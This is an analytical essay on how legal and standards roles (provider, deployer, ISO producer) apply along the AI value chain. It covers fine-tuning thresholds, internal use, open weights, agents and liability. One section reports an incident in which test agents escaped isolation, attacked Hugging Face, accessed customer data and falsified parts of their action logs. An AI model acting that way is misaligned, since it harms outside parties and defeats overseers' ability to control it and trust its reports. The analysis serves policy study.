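The software firm may take over some of the developer's duties if it modifies the model, so it needs to know which parts of its tool belong to the model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) looked for this boundary in existing definitions. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" and related terms, but no clear boundary between the two.

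They trace much of the confusion to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions influenced both ISO/IEC 22989 and the AI Act. In a single 2024 document, the OECD described a model as a component of a system, a representation of something in the world, and a function from inputs to outputs, among other things. ISO/IEC 22989 also treats a model as a representation. This definition suits a weather model better than a chatbot. Training a chatbot to be polite makes it less representative of the text it learned from, but people still consider it a model.

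Sun and colleagues propose that a neural network model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to use them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these and any other components.

This gives fairly clear results for the CV-ranking tool. The standing instructions that the firm puts before each CV are part of the system, as is the database of job descriptions that the tool consults. If the firm trains a small set of extra parameters on old CVs and attaches them to the model, those parameters are part of the model. Filters that block certain outputs are harder to classify. Sun and colleagues mostly treat them as part of the system, but allow that a filter with its own trained parameters might qualify as a model component.

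Developers do not always observe this boundary. They often sell a model together with filters and standing instructions and call the whole package a model. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4. Sun and colleagues argue that the provider of a product containing a general-purpose model should still have the duties of a model provider, however the product is packaged. They also endorse an earlier proposal that providers state in their documentation where the model ends. This would take little effort and would give the software firm a definite boundary to refer to in its contract.

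### The one-third rule

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, rarely makes a company a model provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than an indicative threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original. Sun and colleagues still gave this figure in March 2026.

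Suppose the developer trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the threshold for the software firm to become a provider at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the firm fine-tunes the model with 10²² FLOP, it uses a thousandth of that amount, which is already a lot for a hiring tool. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the model has 100 billion parameters, 10²² FLOP is enough to train it on about 17 million CVs of a thousand tokens each.

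If the firm instead trained the model further with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 40% of the original amount, it would cross the line. At the same rate, this would take 20 billion CVs, more than two for every person alive, so no company will cross it by training on CVs alone. A company that crossed it would have to document its changes and new training data, but not the developer's earlier work. It would also have the Article 55 duties, because the model is above the threshold for systemic risk.

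Developers often keep their training computation secret. If the original model has systemic risk, a company that can neither learn nor estimate the figure should instead use one third of the Act's systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Oddly, a modification of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore make the company a provider if the developer kept its figure secret, but might not if the developer published it.

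The Commission set a threshold mainly because it thinks a company should become a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It expects modifications that reach the threshold to make such a change. It accepts that computation is an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one at present. It acknowledged that few modifications would reach the threshold in 2025 and expected more to reach it later.

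Computation is a practical measure because a company can estimate it in advance and a regulator can check it without studying every possible use. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, accept these advantages but would use technical proxies only as a last resort, when the risk is severe and plausible, rules about uses are impractical, and the benefits outweigh the harm of regulating the wrong models. They point out that developers have made large gains in performance with simple, cheap changes to how they adapt a model.

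Computation is a poor measure of added risk. Sun and colleagues cite work showing that a little fine-tuning can disable a model's safeguards, whereas a much longer training run might change its behaviour less. The one-third rule also allows larger modifications as models grow. A company could use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model in the example, 90 times the amount the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose, without becoming its provider.

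Other researchers would look at the modification itself. One proposal that Sun and colleagues discuss would measure how far the model's behaviour has changed. Another would sort modifications by type, counting rewritten standing instructions as insubstantial and the removal of safeguards as substantial. Both are closer to the risk but harder to apply. The company would have to run the tests or argue about the category, and might not know its legal role until it had finished the work. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the one-third rule and add a separate trigger for removing safeguards, however much computation the modification used.

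The weakness of the rule matters less for the CV-ranking tool, because the software firm is already the provider of a high-risk system and will have to test the result however little computation it used. The rule leaves a larger gap for products that are not high-risk, such as most companion chatbots. A firm could disable the model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning and have none of the model provider's duties, while the developer's documentation would describe a model that behaves quite differently from the one in use.

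### The AlienChat case

A company can also change a product's behaviour without training the model. AlienChat was a Chinese companion app that used another company's language model and charged for subscriptions. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene materials for profit, because the chatbot regularly generated sexually explicit content. The developers argued that the model could already produce such content and that the app only gave users access to it.

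According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at what the developers had done with the model. They had changed its standing instructions, configured its safety constraints and designed how users interacted with it. The court treated this as evidence that they had deliberately encouraged explicit conversations. The two had appealed by January 2026.

The developers did not train the model, so they would score zero under the one-third rule. The reasoning also fits the control and knowledge tests well, because the developers chose the settings and could see the results. But this was a criminal case, in which intent matters a great deal, so it offers less guidance for a firm that causes harm by accident. Sun and colleagues think their definitions would lead to the same conclusion as the court's, though they concede that the main benefit is a clearer analysis of the facts. That first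 claim goes too far, because the definitions can locate a change in the system but cannot establish whether anyone is guilty.

The ISO roles would have helped even less. The app's developers were ISO producers, and so was the company that trained the model.

### Who should carry the duties

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the software trade association BSA, divides the chain into developers, which create models or systems; integrators, which build models into applications; and deployers, which use them. In the recruitment example, the model developer would be the developer, the software firm the integrator and the employer the deployer. This scheme works better here than the ISO roles because it gives the model developer and the software firm different labels.

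BSA argues that each company's responsibilities should fit its role, since each knows different things. Developers know how they built the model but generally not how others use it. Integrators know what they changed. Deployers know how they use the model and often deal directly with the people affected, but they lack insight into how it was trained. BSA compares this to privacy law, which gives different duties to companies that decide why to process personal data and companies that process it for them.

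Reed and colleagues start from almost the same facts. (They use "deployer" for the company in the middle, which adapts the model, and "user" for BSA's deployer.) They conclude that regulation should not place the whole burden on any one party, because no party fully understands how the system works. They are mainly concerned with regulated businesses, such as banks, that use AI and answer to a regulator for the results. Such a business may not know about a risk because a supplier has kept it confidential or is unaware of it too. The risk may also appear only in use, from the way several companies' components interact.

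BSA uses the division of knowledge mainly to limit what each company must do. Reed and colleagues use it to extend duties to companies further up the chain, according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The regulated business keeps the primary responsibility. The second approach is more convincing because a company's ignorance is partly its own choice. The model developer could ask its larger customers what they use the model for, and the software firm could ask employers for anonymised results. If duties extend only to what a company already knows, it has a reason not to ask. BSA's paper also offers no way to handle risks that arise from the interaction of components, such as the career-gap problem in the example.

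Extending duties up the chain is difficult partly because, as Wang and colleagues note, the law is generally reluctant to hold the maker of a general-purpose product liable for what others do with it. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. However, a model developer that runs its own service can see and restrict how people use it to some extent, which a telephone maker usually can't do with calls. Wang and colleagues also reject a general exemption for model developers, because these developers keep control over what they release and a few of them supply most of the market.

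American product liability law offers one way to close the gap, because it can hold every company in the supply chain liable to the injured person and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. A component supplier has a partial defence, since it is generally liable only if the component was defective or if it took a substantial part in the integration. Wang and colleagues think this defence will be hard to apply to AI, because fine-tuning changes the component itself, and a court would have to work out which company's changes caused the harm. That would be slow and expensive. Product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, so a rejected applicant could rarely use it. But a similar rule for discrimination would at least put the expense of working out who caused the harm on the three companies, which have the records, instead of on the applicant.

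## Frontier models: internal use, open weights and autonomous agents

Both role schemes work best when one company makes an AI system and another uses it. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often don't fit this pattern. A developer may keep its best model for its own staff or publish a model for anyone to download. It may also run a model as an agent, a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human supervision.

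### Models used only inside the company

Suppose the model developer in the recruitment example trains a stronger model and, instead of selling it, has its researchers use it to write code and plan experiments. Under ISO/IEC 22989, the developer is the ISO producer, its research department is the ISO customer, and the researchers are users. These labels are correct but of little practical use, because most checks in a value chain happen between companies. A software firm buying access can ask for test results and choose another supplier if the results are poor, but a research department is unlikely to turn down its own company's best model.

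Responsibility plainly belongs to the developer by the tests of control, knowledge and cost. But outsiders cannot tell, sometimes for a long time, whether the developer is meeting it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

The AI Act deals with internal use mainly in its recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own general-purpose model into its own AI system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. The Act's duties for general-purpose models do not apply if the developer uses the model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Summarising the minutes of staff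 meetings would probably qualify for this exception, but ranking applicants for the developer's own vacancies would not, because it affects their rights.

This exemption does not extend to the most capable models. According to the recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant obligations, and the European Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives the same reading. However, the recital and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 both exclude models that a developer uses before release only for research, development and prototyping. A developer could argue that using a model to help design its successor counts as research and development.

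Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. The main argument against coverage is that the Act applies to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market, whereas it applies to AI systems as soon as a company puts them into service. Article 2 also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo replies that a model becomes useful inside a company only as part of a system, with access to tools and data, and that recital 97 then treats it as being on the market. He also argues that a general-purpose model that helps the legal department is not used solely for research. He adds that it would be strange to read the Act as covering a company's weaker, specialised internal tools but not its strongest models.

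His reading is plausible for a systemic-risk model that staff in Europe use for everyday work. It is harder to apply to a model that researchers in California use to build the next one, because the Act counts a company's own use as "putting into service" only if that use is in the EU. Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if staff in the EU use the system's output.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, avoids this problem by basing its main role on training. The text enacted in September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company can therefore have the role before it has a finished model, a product or a customer. A frontier developer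 is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the one at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The developer in the example used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its original model, so it has the Article 55 duties in the EU but would not be a frontier developer in California. It would become one if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP for the internal model.

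SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use is not deployment, but the law still regulates it. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

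This goes further than the AI Act because it explicitly covers internal use. However, the summaries are confidential, and frontier developers with revenue below $500 million do not have to write them. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Models that anyone can download

A model has open weights if its developer publishes the trained parameters. After that, the developer cannot see who is using the model, cut off a user, or withdraw a faulty version from computers that already have it.

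The ISO roles do not show this loss of control. If the software firm downloads an open model and builds the CV-ranking tool on it, the firm and the model's developer are both ISO producers, as before. Someone who downloads the model without building anything is harder to classify. They hardly fit the role of ISO customer, since they may have no business relationship with the developer beyond the licence.

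The AI Act is clearer about the developer. Recital 97 lists direct download among the ways to place a model on the market, so the developer is a provider under the Act. The website that hosts the file has no obvious role, because the definition of a distributor, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), covers companies that make an AI system available, and a file of parameters is only a model.

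Article 2(12) of the Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. The CV-ranking tool would stay covered even if the software firm released it under such a licence. For models, Article 53(2) removes the duties to write technical documentation and to inform downstream providers. This applies only if the licence allows people to use, change and share the model, and the developer publishes the parameters and information about the architecture and usage. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training content.

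The Article 53(2) exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer cannot avoid the stricter duties by openly releasing a frontier model. This limit makes sense because release is the last decision the developer fully controls. Testing before release therefore matters far more than it does for a model offered only through the developer's own service, where the developer can add safeguards later.

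The law is weakest on what happens after release, because the one-third rule rarely applies to someone who removes the model's safeguards. SB 53 has much the same gap. Publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, so the original developer must publish a report on it. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computation a person has used or intends to use, which seems to exclude anyone who makes a small change to another company's model.

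With an open model, the software firm can keep the same version for years and test it as thoroughly as it likes. But it may have nobody to ask about the training data, and the Act doesn't require the developer to prepare information for the firm if the model has no systemic risk. Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement between them, but a developer is unlikely to negotiate one with every company that downloads its model. The firm would probably have to rely on its own tests.

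### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models, including one used only internally. It ran them as agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation but without payment.

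The broadcaster KQED reported that OpenAI had instructed the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

| Party | ISO role | AI Act role |
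|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ISO producer and ISO customer; its evaluation staff are users | Provider of the models it sells in the EU; arguably deployer of the agents |
| METR | ISO partner (evaluator) | None |
| Hugging Face | ISO subject | Probably none |
| Customers whose datasets the agents accessed | ISO subjects | Possibly affected persons, if they are individuals in the EU |
| California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | Relevant authorities | None |

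Hugging Face is a subject under the ISO standard because OpenAI's agents affected it, even though it had no part in the test. This status does not entitle it to a warning, an explanation or compensation. The category could have been useful before the test, since a company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must assess how its systems could affect outsiders. An assessment that identified other companies' servers as at risk might have led to stricter isolation, but this would have depended entirely on the company running the test.

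It is less clear whether anyone was a deployer under the AI Act. The European Commission considers that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, as OpenAI was doing. It would be odd if a company stopped being the deployer because its agents ignored their limits, since that is when someone most needs to be responsible for them.

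However, the Act may not have applied to the test. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a system or model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant to run the evaluation in isolation, so an accidental escape does not easily count as real-world testing. But the exclusion is harder to apply to any model that was already on sale. Even if OpenAI was a deployer, it would have had few duties in that role, because Article 26 concerns high-risk systems and Annex III does not list hacking tests as high-risk. The Article 55 duties on model providers are more relevant. They apply throughout a model's life, including development before release, but it is uncertain whether they cover a model the developer never intends to release.

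SB 53 applied to frontier developers' internal use, but it did not require a report of this incident. At a hearing in August, an Office of Emergency Services official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. METR later found that some agents had falsified small parts of the records of their actions, which might fit. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the official may still have been right. Later in August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

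California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The case is at an early stage, with no sign yet of a ruling.

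Neither of these laws requires the state to show that OpenAI was a provider, producer or deployer. They apply to businesses generally, and the state argues that AI developers must operate safely "like any business". General laws are therefore a useful fallback where the role schemes leave a gap, but they give a company less guidance beforehand about what precautions to take. The state is seeking court orders, civil penalties, surrender of profits, and repayment of any money that OpenAI obtained improperly, so Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of dealing with the attack.

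### Responsibility and practical control

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act's roles suit agents poorly. Like BSA, they find that knowledge is divided along the chain, but they also point out that model providers usually have more expertise and money. The model provider cannot foresee every risk that arises when another company gives the agent particular tools and permissions, and that company may lack the technical means to monitor or stop the agent.

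Suppose the software firm turns its CV-ranking tool into an agent that searches for candidates, emails them and books interviews. The employer gives the agent access to a mailbox, and one night the agent sends rejection letters to 200 people whom the recruiters wanted to meet. The employer is the deployer and must arrange human oversight. But if the firm has not built a way to pause the agent or hold its messages for approval, the employer can do little to stop the letters before they go out.

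Gardhouse and colleagues warn that risk management suffers when responsibility is "decoupled from practical control". They base this on American experience with software companies that shifted the work of managing risks to end users. The warning is reasonable for the AI Act, but that experience doesn't show that the same thing has happened under it. They find the many-hands problem most difficult with companies that make the tools agents use, such as the email service in the example. These companies are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, which relies mainly on contracts to get information from them. ISO/IEC 22989 might count the email company as an AI partner, but none of that role's four sub-roles fits.

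The Hugging Face incident supports only part of this argument. OpenAI built the models, chose the test and ran the environment, so its responsibility did not depend on information from a long chain of other companies. It had formal authority over its agents but lost practical control of them. Clearer roles along the value chain would have made little difference, but a duty to monitor internal tests and report escapes could have helped. Gardhouse and colleagues see some promise in laws such as SB 53 that place duties on the developer instead of classifying each system, but they warn that such laws may miss smaller companies with very capable agents.

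The ISO roles have a good defence against this criticism, because a vocabulary does not need to assign duties, and companies can combine its broad roles to describe new cases without waiting for an amendment. The table above does this for Hugging Face without much difficulty. The roles also apply only to people and organisations. METR found that one agent had assigned work to hundreds of other agents, but under the standard it was still part of OpenAI's system, so nobody could describe it as the responsible "user".

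This defence works for the standard, but not for a company that relies on the standard to divide responsibility. When OpenAI is producer, customer and user at once, the labels do not show who in the company should watch the agents or have the power to stop a test, so OpenAI would have to assign those jobs by name.

Outsiders also need to know whose agent they are dealing with. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap", in which technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes registering agents and linking each one to an identified legal person. This could help an applicant who receives a strange email from a recruiting agent. It would probably have helped Hugging Face less, since an agent that breaks into a server is unlikely to present its registration.

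### Who pays after harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was at fault. It covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier products.

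The directive's "manufacturer" resembles the ISO producer, since both develop the product. But a company that puts its own name on somebody else's product is also a manufacturer under the directive, while under ISO/IEC 22989 it might be only a provider. The directive also holds the maker of a defective component liable if the manufacturer built that component into the product. For the CV-ranking tool, the software firm is the manufacturer and the model developer could be liable as a component maker. ISO/IEC 22989 has no component-maker role, so both would be ISO producers.

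If an agent orders the wrong medicine and a patient is injured, the patient could claim the full amount from either the company that built the agent or the developer of a defective model inside it. The two companies would then divide the cost between themselves, as under American law. Unpredictable behaviour would not automatically excuse them. Blycha and colleagues note that a court assessing a defect must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after release.

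Only individuals can claim under the directive, however, and only for death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. As a company, Hugging Face could not have claimed even if the attack had happened after December, and a rejected applicant could not claim for discrimination alone.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If the software firm builds such a model into a tool it sells, the firm is liable for the model's defects. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes it available also becomes a manufacturer. This rule has no computation threshold, so a company that removes the safeguards from an open model and sells the modified model could be liable for the harm it causes.
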